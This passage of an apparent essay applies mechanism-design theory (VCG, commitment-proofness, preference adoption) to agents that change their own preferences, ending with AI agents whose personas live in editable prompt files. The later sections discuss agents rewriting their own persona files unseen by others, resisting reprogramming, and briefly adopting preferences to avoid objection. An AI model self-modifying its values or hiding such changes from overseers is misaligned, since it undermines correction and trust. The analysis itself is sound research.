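The bracket is total welfare, apart from what the others spent on their own investments, and the agent cannot influence the last term. *Investment Incentives in Near-Optimal Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2020) points out that the agent therefore does best for itself by maximizing total welfare, both when it invests and when it reports. Economists trace this result to *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem* (Rogerson, 1992), which studied groups whose members first invest and then have to agree on a collective action.

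Under VCG, it makes no difference to an investor whether the other bidders can see the investment, because those bidders do best to report honestly either way. This isn't true of the ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays their own bid. Quint and Kojima (2024), in *Symmetric Equilibrium in Pre-Auction Investment*, show that when investments are hidden, the ordinary auction and the second-price auction have the same symmetric equilibria, in which all bidders invest in the same way. When rivals can see investments, they may bid differently against a bidder who has become stronger. According to earlier work that Quint and Kojima cite, the ordinary auction can then lead to too little investment.

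### Why rules that reward lying reward waste

VCG is strategyproof and always picks the outcome with the highest total value. In *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015) prove that a rule that always picks this outcome leads agents to invest efficiently if and only if it is strategyproof.

To see why, suppose a city gives the plot away to whoever values it most. If the city relied on reports, Kira could gain 10 by falsely claiming to value the plot at 20. If the city could instead observe people's values directly, she couldn't lie, but she could still invest in the plans. If they now cost 12, she would gain 20 − 12 = 8, but total welfare would fall from 15 to 8.

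If the plans cost exactly 10, they cost as much as they add, so their net value as an investment is zero. But Kira still gains 20 − 10 = 10 from them, the same as from the lie, entirely because they change the city's decision.

The same construction works for any profitable lie. Suppose an agent with preference u would gain g by reporting v, which would lead to outcome x. If the agent instead really changes from u to v, at a cost equal to what the change adds to its value for x, it also gains g. (If the lie understates its value for x, the "cost" is a saving, as when a firm sells off equipment.) Total welfare, net of this cost, is then what x would have been worth under the original preferences. It can't have risen, because the rule was already picking the best outcome by those preferences. Adding slightly less than g to the cost keeps the change profitable for the agent but lowers total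 welfare.

The argument applies only if such an investment is available, so a rule that isn't strategyproof may work well if agents have few ways to invest. Hatfield and colleagues also show that the closer a mechanism comes to being strategyproof and efficient, the closer it comes to inducing efficient investment. For example, auctions in which all winners pay the same price give approximately the right incentives in large markets.

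A similar result applies to education. Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2014), in *Investment Incentives in Labor Market Matching*, study workers who can invest in skills before a central procedure matches them with firms. If the procedure picks the stable matching that is best for workers, their investments are nearly efficient. (A matching is stable if no worker and firm would both rather leave it to work with each other.)

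### Several investors

The guarantee for VCG covers one investor at a time, so a group can still fail to invest even when its members would all gain by investing together. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three bidders, where either the first can win alone or the other two can win together. The first values winning at 10. The other two each value it at 0 but can raise this to 9 by paying 1.

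If both invest, they win together and total welfare is 9 + 9 − 2 = 16. Each pays a price of 1 and gains 7. But if only one of them invests, the first bidder still wins, because 10 is more than 9, and the investor loses the 1 it spent. If each expects the other not to invest, neither will, and total welfare stays at 10.

Quint and Kojima explain that in VCG auctions of advertising slots, when a bidder changes its investment, a single function closely related to total welfare changes by exactly the same amount as that bidder's profit. Bidders who keep improving their own choices therefore all raise this function, but they can stop at a local maximum below the highest one, as in the example with three bidders.

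The results so far also assume that an investment changes only the investor's own value. *Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments* (Matsushima and Noda, 2020) covers actions that can affect anyone's value, such as negative campaigns. Suppose Kira has her plans, values the plot at 20, and can spend 3 to convince Leo that it is worth only 5 to him. She would win anyway, but now she pays 5 instead of 15, so the campaign gains her 7 while reducing total welfare by 3.

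Matsushima and Noda show that the version of VCG described above generally fails in such cases, because agents are tempted to weaken each other. A simpler version pays each agent the total value that the others get and charges it a fixed fee. Kira would then receive total welfare minus the fee, and the campaign would leave her 3 worse off. This removes the temptation, but Matsushima and Noda note that the usual version raises more revenue.

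### A truthful rule with a 99% guarantee

VCG has to find the best possible outcome, which can be too hard to compute. A standard example is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Finding the exact solution may take too long when there are many items, so designers use faster rules that come close to the best outcome.

These rules can still be truthful. Suppose each item belongs to a different bidder, and everyone knows each item's size but only its owner knows its value. If raising a winning bid never makes it lose, the designer can charge each winner the lowest bid that would have won, and bidding honestly is then a dominant strategy.

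One might expect a truthful rule that always achieves 99% of the best possible welfare to do almost as well when a bidder can invest. Akbarpour and colleagues show that it may achieve almost nothing. Their rule packs only the most valuable item if that item accounts for at least 99% of the total value of all the items. Otherwise it finds the best packing. Suppose the bag has a capacity of 1 and there are three bidders:

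```
            A       B       C
size        0.4     0.6     0.5
value       0.01    1       0.5
```

The rule packs A and B, for a total of 1.01. It would pack A at any value above zero, so A's price is zero.

Now suppose A can pay 200 to raise its value from 0.01 to 200.02. This is worthwhile for A, whose net gain is then 0.02 instead of 0.01. But A's item now accounts for more than 99% of the total value, so the rule packs it alone. Total welfare is 200.02 − 200 = 0.02. Packing B as well would have raised it to 1.02, so the rule achieves about 2% of the possible welfare. With a smaller starting value for A, this percentage can be arbitrarily close to zero.

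The rule still satisfies its guarantee when the decision is made, packing 200.02 out of a possible 201.02. But A has already spent 200 to create that value. After subtracting this cost, only 1.02 of the possible value remains, and the rule leaves out 1 of it.

This doesn't contradict Hatfield and colleagues' equivalence result, which requires the rule to be exactly efficient. Their results for rules that fall slightly short of efficiency measure the shortfall in absolute terms, and a shortfall of 1 is large when only 1.02 is at stake.

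### Confirming negative externalities

Akbarpour and colleagues trace the problem to one kind of side effect. They call a change in a bidder's values *confirming* if the bidder's value for the outcome it already gets rises at least as much as its value for any other outcome. A's investment is confirming because A was already in the bag and came to value being there more. The *externality* of a change is how much it changes the others' total value plus how much it changes the bidder's payment. B loses 1 and A's payment stays at zero, so the externality here is −1.

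A *confirming negative externality* is therefore a loss that others suffer when a bidder comes to care more about what it was already getting, and that the bidder's payment doesn't make up for. A truthful rule with none of these keeps its guarantee when one bidder can invest. More precisely, a rule keeps a guarantee of β if and only if every confirming change satisfies

```
externality ≥ βW* − W
```

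where W is the total welfare under the rule before the change and W* is the best possible at that point. In the example, both are 1.01 and β is 0.99, so the rule could afford a loss of about 0.01 but not a loss of 1.

A cruder rule can therefore be safer. The "smart greedy" rule packs items in order of value per unit of size until one doesn't fit, then chooses either that set or the single most valuable item, whichever is worth more. It guarantees only half of the best welfare, but because it has no confirming negative externalities, the guarantee still holds with an investor. In the preprint of their 2023 paper, Akbarpour and colleagues apply it to the same three bidders. It packs only B, and A would have to pay 0.4 to get in, which makes A's investment unprofitable. Total welfare is 1 out of a possible 1.02.

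Harmful investments are still possible under such rules. In an example from Akbarpour and colleagues' 2020 paper, a bag with a capacity of 20 holds two items of size 10, each worth 11. A third bidder's item has size 11 and is worth 12, but the bidder can raise its value to 14 by paying 1. The smart greedy rule would then pack only this item, at a price of 12.1, so the bidder gains 0.9 by investing. Total welfare falls from 22 to 13, which is a large loss, though 13 is still more than half of 22. Under VCG, the bidder would have to pay 22 and so would not invest.

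Designers can also get guarantees above 50%. Akbarpour and colleagues found that an existing family of fast knapsack rules, with guarantees as close to 100% as one likes, can lose everything in the same way as the 99% rule. They modified these rules to remove the confirming negative externalities. The modified rules are somewhat slower, but the same guarantees hold with or without an investor.

The theorem covers only rules that don't use chance. Suppose a rule packs the bag optimally or leaves it empty, with equal probability. It achieves half of the best welfare on average and has no externalities. But a lone bidder who could pay 2 to raise its value from 0 to 3 won't do so, because it would win only half the time. Welfare is then 0, when it could have been 1.

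### Investing in order to win

In the knapsack example, A had no need to influence the decision. *Efficient Investments in the Implementation Problem* (Tomoeda 2018) studies people who invest early in order to influence it. A city has to build either a baseball field or a soccer field on a vacant lot. Each group of fans gets more out of its field if it spends money on equipment and coaching, which it can do before or after the decision. At the best level of spending, baseball fans spend 1.5 and get a field worth 3 to them, while soccer fans spend 1 and get a field worth 2 to them. Baseball is the better choice because its net value is 1.5, compared with 1 for soccer.

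Suppose the city picks the field with the higher net value at the time of the decision and charges nobody. If the soccer fans spend their 1 in advance, they can't recover it whatever the city decides, so the soccer field's net value to them is now 2. This exceeds the other field's 1.5, so the city picks the soccer field. The fans gain 1 instead of 0, but total welfare falls from 1.5 to 1. Under VCG they would have to pay 1.5 for the field, so spending early would leave them with 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5.

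Tomoeda calls the condition that prevents this *commitment-proofness*. Imagine that an agent can change its preference from u to any v, but has to pay the largest amount by which the change raises its value for any outcome:

```
K(u, v) = max{0, the largest v(x) − u(x) over all outcomes x}
```

Let p(v, u_-i) be what the agent pays when it reports v and the others report u_-i. A rule is commitment-proof if no such change is ever worthwhile:

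```
v(f(v, u_-i)) − p(v, u_-i) − K(u, v) ≤ u(f(u, u_-i)) − p(u, u_-i)
```

for every agent and every u, v and u_-i. The left side judges the result by the new preference minus the cost of adopting it, and the right side is what the agent gets by staying as it is.

Every strategyproof rule is commitment-proof. Changing preferences from u to v costs the agent at least as much as it adds to the value of the resulting outcome, so the agent's payoff after the change, net of that cost, is at most u(f(v, u_-i)) − p(v, u_-i). An agent who kept u and reported v would get exactly this amount, which under a strategyproof rule is never more than the payoff from reporting u.

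The reverse isn't true, partly because K may include increases in value that the agent never receives. In one of Tomoeda's examples, an agent could gain 1 by lying, because the false report would get it an outcome worth 2 at a price of 1. Actually adopting the reported preference would raise its value for that outcome from 2 to 5, but would also raise its value for another outcome from 0 to 5. K would equal the larger increase, so the agent would end up with 5 − 1 − 5 = −1.

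K also gives no refund to an agent that comes to value things less. Suppose a project is worth 8 to Mona and 4 to Nils, and the rule uses payments to divide the total equally, so Mona pays Nils 2 and each ends up with 6. If she falsely claims that the project is worth only 4 to her, she pays nothing and gains 2. But if she really came to value it at 4, she would end up with 4 instead of 6. Raising her value wouldn't help either, since she would bear the whole cost and get back only half. Tomoeda proves that picking the best outcome and dividing the total equally is always commitment-proof. The payments also add up to zero, which an efficient and strategyproof rule can't generally achieve.

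His main theorem is that a planner can make every equilibrium efficient, including the investments, exactly when the rule is commitment-proof. The theorem assumes that agents know each other's costs, can't undo their investments, and can also invest after the decision on the same terms. It also assumes that they discount the future at least slightly, so that spending early is always worse than waiting.

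This result depends on the soccer fans being able to invest later. Because they could spend the same money after the decision, spending it early can't raise the net value of their field by more than the amount spent. K is therefore never more than the real cost of an early investment, and a commitment-proof rule makes all such investments unprofitable.

If nobody can invest after the decision, even VCG can have an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose the soccer fans invest and value their field at 2. The baseball fans would have to pay 2 to win, but their field is worth at most 1.5 to them after costs, so they don't invest and the city builds the soccer field. If the baseball fans can invest later, their field is already worth 1.5 to them when the city decides, and the soccer fans have to pay for taking it away. Tomoeda proves that without later investment, no rule can eliminate every inefficient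 equilibrium.

### When the change creates nothing

Kira's plans make the plot more useful. Suppose she instead spends the 4 on hypnosis that makes her want the plot more, so that its value to her again rises from 10 to 20. The theorems treat the two cases identically because they depend only on the new value and its cost. Hypnosis gains her 1 and raises total welfare by 1, measured by her new value. Measured by her original value, she loses 9 because she has spent 19 on a plot worth 10, and total welfare also falls by 9, from 15 to 10 − 4 = 6.

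VCG therefore aligns Kira's interests with total welfare under either standard, as long as she and the planner use the same one. If she uses her new value and the planner uses her original one, she will choose hypnosis, which the planner will count as a loss of 9. An investment in plans rarely causes such a disagreement, because there is little reason to exclude the value it adds.

The standard also affects how much protection a cost provides. When the city gave the plot away, Kira was willing to pay 12 for the plans because they gained her 8 by her new value. Hypnosis at the same price would lose her 2 by her original value. A high enough cost can therefore protect a rule that isn't strategyproof from agents that plan by their original preferences. A strategyproof rule is protected from these agents even without a cost, and even if it is inefficient. Lying doesn't benefit them under such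 a rule, and adopting a preference leads to the same outcome as lying, at an extra cost.

This protects the agent from a bad choice, but it may not protect anyone else. Under the 99% rule, A wouldn't pay for the change, because it would lose 200 by its original value. If the change were free, A would have no reason to avoid it, since A would stay in the bag at a price of zero. If A came to care intensely about its place for some unrelated reason, B would lose its place, and total welfare by the original values would fall from 1.01 to 0.01.

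Commitment-proofness offers less protection when agents judge the outcome by their original preferences. Mona had no reason to lower her value for the project to 4 if she judged the result by her new value. By her original value, she would gain 2 from the change, the same as from the lie, because she would pay nothing for a project worth 8 to her. Changes made after the decision also lose their role in Tomoeda's argument, because they can no longer affect the outcome and so are of no use to an agent that plans by its original preference.

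The adopted standard has a different problem when changes are cheap, because it would make hypnotizing a bidder before every auction the efficient policy. If hypnosis could raise Kira's value to 1,000 for the same 4, she would gain 1,000 − 15 − 4 = 981, and a planner who counts new values would record a total welfare of 996.

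## What a genuine change leaves behind after the decision

In the budget vote with Dora and Emil, Finn could raise the mean from 46.7 to his ideal of 60 by claiming to want 100 or by coming to want it. But after a genuine change, he will make his later decisions as someone who wants 100.

### The next budget

Suppose that a year later Dora and Emil also want 60. If Finn lied the first time, he still wants 60, so he can change his report to suit the new situation. He reports 60 honestly, and the budget is (60 + 60 + 60)/3 = 60. If he adopted an ideal of 100, he still reports 100, although that report suited last year's situation, and the budget is (60 + 60 + 100)/3 = 73.3. This is 13.3 above his original ideal and 26.7 below his new one.

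Whether the change was a mistake by Finn's original standard depends on what the others go on to want. Measure his loss by the distance between the budget and 60. Compared with staying honest, having an ideal of 100 saves him 13.3 in any year when Dora and Emil want 40, and costs him 13.3 in any year when they want 60. If q is the chance that they want 60 in a given later year, and they otherwise want 40, a permanent change is worth this much on average in each later year:

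```
13.3 × (1 − 2q)
```

If q is below one half, the change keeps paying and Finn has no reason to undo it. If q is above one half, he would like it to wear off after the first vote. If it can't wear off, he has to set the later losses against the first year's gain. With a discount factor of γ per year, the total is

```
13.3 × [1 + (1 − 2q) × γ/(1 − γ)]
```

If Dora and Emil are certain to move to 60 and stay there, q is 1 and the total is positive only if γ is below one half, which means Finn cares less than half as much about next year's budget as about this year's.

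A change that fades is easier to accept. Suppose a share ρ of the change survives each year, so that Finn's ideal falls from 100 to 60 + 40ρ, then to 60 + 40ρ², and so on. If the others have moved to 60 for good, the change is worthwhile when γρ is below one half. A planner with a γ of 0.9 would therefore accept the change only if it lost at least 44% of its strength every year.

Finn could also adopt a milder ideal. This helps if large misses are disproportionately bad, for example if his loss is the square of the distance. With one later budget that matters as much as the first, his best choice is an ideal of 80. The budgets are then 53.3 and 66.7, each 6.7 away from 60, for a total loss of 89. Staying at 60 or moving to 100 would each give a total loss of 178.

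Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) reached a similar compromise for central banks. A society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, because this lowers inflation. But such a banker does too little for employment when a large supply shock hits, so the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A government can reduce the damage by keeping the power to dismiss the banker at some penalty to itself, because the banker then gives way to the government in extreme cases.

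### Arranging to change back

Finn would do best by his original standard if he went back to wanting 60 right after the first vote. He has to arrange this in advance, in a way he can't cancel later, because once he wants 100 he will prefer a budget of 73.3 to one of 60 and will cancel the change back if he can. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the related question of whether AI agents will let people reprogram their preferences.

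Adopting a second new preference the following year can't take the place of changing back, because the Finn who wants 100 will choose whatever brings the budget closest to 100. To match the liar every year, an agent has to return to its original preference before each decision and plan from there. Shortening a change in this way reduces its disadvantages for the agent, but also makes it more like a lie.

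### What dynamic mechanism design covers

In economics, dynamic mechanism design is the study of repeated decisions by people whose preferences change. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes one of the field's main rules, the dynamic pivot mechanism of Bergemann and Välimäki, which applies the VCG charge in every period.

The preference changes in this literature usually have ordinary causes. *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (2019) mentions advertisers who learn from past ads how profitable clicks are, and customers who form habits by using a product. An advertiser's new valuation is a better-informed estimate of the same thing, so there is little reason to prefer the old one. Finn's ideal of 100, however, doesn't reflect any new information about budgets.

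Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, comes closer to Finn's case. Tian's AI agent has a private "behavioral objective" in each period, and what it does in one period may affect its objective in the next. But its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs in each period, each measured by its objective at that time. This is the adopted standard, and it makes Tian's agent similar to the hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. The agent has a reason to take any available action that would make it easier to please.

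Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, keeps both standards and weighs them as Bernheim and colleagues do. A person can adopt any worldview for free but can't bind their later selves, who will act on it. Suppose there are two worldviews, and each favours its own extreme action, worth 1 under that worldview and −3 under the other. A compromise is worth 0 under both. Someone split evenly between the worldviews values either extreme action at −1. If they converted fully to one worldview, they would take its extreme action from then on and value it at 1. With a weight of λ on the current worldview, each future period after converting is worth

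```
(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ
```

compared with 0 for the compromise. Liu proves that if λ is above one half, this person sticks with the compromise forever in every stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which choices depend only on the current worldview. Nothing stops them from converting except what they would do afterwards.

### Who does the weeding?

Many decisions succeed only if somebody acts on them. Suppose Olga and Piet share a yard, which will become a garden if both agree and a car park if they don't. A garden needs weeding, and only Olga has time for it. By their original preferences, the possible results are worth:

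```
                    Olga           Piet
tended garden       10 − 4 = 6     8
neglected garden    7              −2
car park            0              3
```

The 4 is how much Olga dislikes weeding. She tells Piet that she loves it, and he agrees to the garden. If she was lying, she lets the weeds grow, because that gives her 7 rather than 6. If she has really come to love weeding, she does it, which leaves her with 6 by her original preferences and Piet with 8 instead of −2. The rule chose "garden" in both cases, but the garden gets weeded only if her preferences really changed.

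If Piet would have agreed anyway, Olga loses 1 by genuinely changing her preference. As with the AI that gave itself an aversion to breaking promises, the benefit comes from the other side's response. Piet prefers the garden only if he thinks the chance of weeding is above 50%. If a claim would persuade him with probability p and a genuine change always would, lying is worth 7p to Olga and changing is worth 6. Changing is better for her if p is below about 86%. Piet then gets 8, which is much better for him than a car park or a neglected garden.

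Repeating the choice gives a liar some reason to weed, but it may not be enough. Suppose Olga and Piet make this choice every year for ten years, and Piet knows that she dislikes weeding. He could threaten to choose the car park after any year of neglect. But in the tenth year she has nothing left to lose by neglecting the garden, so he will choose the car park that year however much she weeded before. She then has no reason to weed in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If Piet knows that she loves weeding, he can expect her to weed in the tenth year as in any other.

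A genuine change in preferences lasts after the decision, which Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, considers a reason to want a conscience. The tastes that emerge in Frank's model help people commit to actions that will later seem unattractive. Frank adds that being known to blush when lying can be a great advantage where trust matters.

Designers of rules for AI agents face the same problem as Piet. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) looks for mechanisms that give agents a reason to be obedient as well as honest. Tian points out that honesty and obedience can't be treated separately, because an agent can make a false report and then take whatever hidden action suits it best, as Olga did when she lied. Olga gains 1 by not weeding, so the fine has to exceed 1 if Piet always notices the neglect, and 4 if he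 notices it a quarter of the time. With an adopter, Piet needs neither the fine nor the inspections.

The same reliability can become a burden. If Olga hurts her back and weeding now costs her 12, tending the garden is worth 10 − 12 = −2 to her by her original preferences. She may carry on anyway if she loves weeding enough, whereas she would stop if she had never liked it.

### Deterrents that need a false statement

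Penalties and inspections usually work by comparing what people say with what is true. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Chen and colleagues) studies loan applicants who can either exaggerate their income or really raise it, perhaps by taking a second job. An audit catches only the exaggeration, so the threat of one encourages applicants to raise their income. In an example from *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), an applicant loses 0.6 by earning a credential and 0.2 by faking an asset report, plus another 2 if the lender notices the fake. With a 5% chance of detection, the average loss from faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, it rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

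A lender is happy with this result, because the second job makes the loan safer. Dora and Emil have less reason to be. Suppose Finn expects to lose F on average if he lies, through fines or damage to his reputation, and c in later decisions if he changes his ideal. Either method gains him 13.3 now. He picks the one that loses him less, and keeps his original ideal and reports it truthfully only if both losses exceed 13.3. If c is 5, raising F from 2 to 20 leads Finn to change his ideal instead of lying. The budget is still 60, but Dora and Emil now have a colleague who actually wants 100.

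Better inspection doesn't help, just as the perfect lie detector didn't. An adopter would pass even the expensive audits in Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet's *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information* (2025), which reveal the true utility of whoever wins a resource. A norm of honesty may encourage adoption, as a higher fine does.

The timing of inspections can matter, though. If an inspector may come at any point in the following year, Finn can't safely return to his old ideal before the next vote. If the others move to 60 in the meantime, keeping his ideal of 100 leaves him 13.3 worse off, which wipes out his gain.

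### Efficient by which preferences?

Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Whether an outcome meets this definition depends on which preferences are used to judge it, so after everyone has adopted new preferences, the same outcome can be optimal under the new ones but not the old, or the reverse.

Rosa and Sven are farmers who want to dig a shared reservoir. Each of them values a unit of size at 3, and a reservoir of size x costs x²/2. The rule picks the size that maximizes their total value minus the cost, and divides the cost in proportion to their values per unit. If those values are a and b, the best size is a + b. With their original values, the size is 6 and the cost is 18. Each pays 9 for a reservoir worth 18 to them, and so gains 9.

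Suppose both can change how much they value the reservoir, and the designer reads their values directly. Caring less reduces one's share of the cost. If Sven keeps his value of 3, Rosa does best by lowering hers to 1.5, which gives her a gain of 10.1, measured by her original value. But Sven has the same incentive, and the only values that leave neither with a reason to change are 2 and 2. For example, if Sven's value is 2, Rosa gains 8 by adopting a value of 2, but only 7.5 by adopting 1 or staying at 3.

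The reservoir now has size 4 and costs 8, so each pays 4. This is what each of them gains from the two reservoirs, with the cost split equally:

```
                     size 6    size 4
by original value    9         8
by adopted value     3         4
```

Size 4 is Pareto optimal under the farmers' adopted values, and both now prefer it to size 6, although both would have been better off with size 6 by their original values. An economist who surveyed them after the decision would find that both were satisfied and that the reservoir's size was efficient.

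Real policies raise a milder form of this problem. Vora and Zappala (2025), in *Endogenous Green Preferences*, used surveys from 38 countries to compare birth cohorts. People who had experienced stricter environmental policies in early adulthood were more supportive of such policies later in life. Vora and Zappala note that a policy may therefore produce some of its own support, which makes it harder to judge whether the attitudes are appropriate. In Liu's model of chosen worldviews, the utility people can expect to experience never falls along a deterministic equilibrium path, but Liu similarly cautions that this doesn't rank policies that lead people to different worldviews.

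If Rosa and Sven had lied about their values instead of changing them, they would also have ended up with a reservoir of size 4, but they could still admit the lie and enlarge it to size 5. That would cost another 4.5, and the extra unit is worth 6 to them in total, so they would gain 1.5. After a genuine change, the extra unit is worth only 4 to them, less than the 4.5 it would cost, so they leave the reservoir as it is.

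## Taking on preferences through prompts and personas

Nothing so far has depended on how Finn or Olga came to want something new. A single sentence can change the preferences of an agent built on a language model. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text. The agent acts by continuing its *context*, a text that holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its earlier actions.

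Suppose such an agent votes on the budget in Ana's place, and its instructions include the line "You want a budget of 50." Someone changes the 50 to 80, and the agent reports 80. The report is true if the line gives the agent its preference, but it is a misreport if the line is more like a script and the agent has some other preference.

### How text becomes a preference

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why a sentence can have this effect. A model first learns to predict a wide range of writing, and to do that well it must work out how many kinds of people and fictional characters would think and act. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant. A description in the context changes which character's words and actions the model predicts. The paper cites experiments that found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to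 traits such as flattery. Instructions, examples and further training can strengthen or weaken these patterns.

A preference can enter an agent's context through the system prompt, worked examples or saved notes. The system prompt is a block of instructions that developers train models to give extra weight. It often includes a persona, meaning a name and character for the agent. Worked examples show the agent behaving in the desired way. Fourteen sample conversations were once enough to get a rudimentary assistant out of a model with no assistant training. Many agents also save notes, which software adds to the context of later sessions.

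| Where the preference is | Who usually writes it | What it costs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer or user | Some extra text in every request | Delete the lines |
| Worked examples | Developer or user | More text than a description | Remove them or start a new conversation |
| Persona file | User, sometimes the agent | The same as a system prompt | Restore the old version |
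| Stored memory | Agent, often at a user's request | Builds up over many sessions | Find and delete the notes |

Prompts and personas don't alter the model itself, so a change can take effect with the next request or session, but the model has to process the added text each time. The persona and related instructions for one agent in Fraile Navarro (2026), *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, came to about 17,000 characters.

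### A persona file that the agent can edit

OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents around the clock, keeps each agent's persona in a text file named SOUL.md. According to the *SOUL.md personality guide*, the program inserts this file into the context in normal sessions. The guide includes a prompt that users can paste in to have the agent rewrite the file, for example by giving itself strong opinions and deleting every rule that sounds corporate. The *SOUL.md template*, a starting version of the file, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent tell the user about any change.

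According to the guide, the file is only for voice, stance and style, but a line about a budget would enter the context in the same way. An agent with such a file therefore has something like the power Everitt and colleagues gave their self-modifying agents. Under the template, the agent need only tell its user about the change, so the other voters might never learn of it.

Other developers give the agent less control. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes a setup in which the user edits the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, and the agent saves facts about the user to a separate memory. These facts don't change the persona, but they enter the context at the next session and could still affect the agent's choices.

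It is unclear how often agents would use this power. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 into a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, plus a copy that it could revise once it had gathered enough important memories. In runs of 40 steps, five agents revised their copies when the threshold was low, two when it was medium and one when it was high.

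In nine longer runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27, concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Harsher conditions didn't lead to more revisions in the runs that Ng and colleagues compared, but most agents died, often before they could revise anything. The agents also saw their old and current profiles side by side, which may have suggested that they should change. Ng and colleagues warn that an edited profile doesn't show that an agent's values or actions have changed.

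### Choices as well as words

The earlier test of genuine change is based on what an agent does, so what a model says about itself is weak evidence that its preferences have changed. Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and the two often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies this distinction to models.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a large gap of this kind. They gave 12 models an agreeable persona and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. They also tested whether the models dropped their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed, as agreeable people are more likely to do. Questionnaire scores strongly predicted whether a model had been given the persona, with a regression coefficient of 3.6 to 4.4, where zero would mean no predictive value. For the moral dilemmas,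 the coefficient was between −0.05 and 0.32. A persona with strong self-control also changed how the models described themselves but had no clear effect on the risks they took in a card game.

This result may reflect the personas more than prompts in general, since an agreeable character doesn't have to give way on moral dilemmas, even if agreeable people often do. Han and colleagues also tested only models that don't reason at length before answering.

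Preferences that a prompt states outright seem to carry over better. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. They estimated a utility for each task from many such choices, then built a probe, a formula that predicts these utilities from the model's internal activity. When they added a line such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the models' choices shifted, and the probe's scores for the affected tasks shifted with them, at a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 when the subject came up only inside another kind of task, such as a maths problem about cheese.

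Negotiation experiments show that a persona can also affect how much money a model makes. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), sellers with a competitive persona won 65% of about 250 games and sold at an average price of 56, while altruistic sellers won 15% and sold at 44. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), happy buyers reached a deal 28.9% of the time and angry buyers 0.4%. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compares models with people in a dispute between a buyer and a seller. Agreeableness lowered GPT-4's score in both roles, while no personality trait was significantly associated with the human participants' scores. Assigned traits may therefore affect models more than real traits affect people, at least in this setting.

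But a competitive seller that was only pretending to care about the price would bargain the same way. Telling the two apart by what they do elsewhere is easier with software than with people, because a tester can copy the agent. *ContextEcho* (2026), a set of tests covering 23 models, does this for long coding sessions by saving a session at some point and questioning a copy, so that the questions don't disturb the original. A tester could likewise copy the agent that voted for 80 and have the copy set a similar budget by itself. The agent passes if the copy writes 80 without having recognized the test.

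Prompts are also imprecise. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) describes prompting a model to be more risk-averse, then asking it to choose between a stock fund and US government bonds. The prompt moved the choice in the right direction, but it is hard to produce gradual changes with such prompts, and they also activate unrelated concepts. In the earlier examples, Finn's best compromise was an ideal of exactly 80, and Gina gained by making her utility exactly linear. An agent that relies on prompts to make such changes might overshoot or change something else too.

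### When the prompt fades or disappears

Prompted preferences tend to weaken as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and eventually returned to their default behaviour. One proposed cause is that the instructions make up a smaller share of the context as it grows.

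The default isn't perfectly stable either. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal activity of models with no system prompt, over 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind of topic. The models stayed close to the usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

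Fraile Navarro studied what happens when the persona disappears. An OpenClaw agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. The software had supplied the persona at the start of the session but left it out of later turns, although the conversation was still in the context. When Fraile Navarro recreated this, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, compared with none of the 20 in which the persona was present on every turn.

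Losing the persona didn't always have this effect. After a conversation with a person, rich in Paul's character, none of 20 agents began treating Paul as someone else, but after a single automated check-in, all 10 sessions went wrong. Restoring the persona within the same conversation brought Paul back in all five attempts. Contradicting the agent, as the user had done, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 recovered agents who was speaking, only one answered as Paul. The others identified themselves as Claude, the underlying model, though some mentioned Paul as a label.

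This fragility is useful to an agent that wants to change only briefly. Finn's new self would have resisted changing back after the vote. With a language model, the software can include "You want a budget of 100" in the request that fills in the ballot and leave it out of the next one, so the agent never gets a chance to object. But a line that lasts for a single request is hard to distinguish from a lie, unlike one that stays in a persona file for a year and may guide hundreds of other choices.

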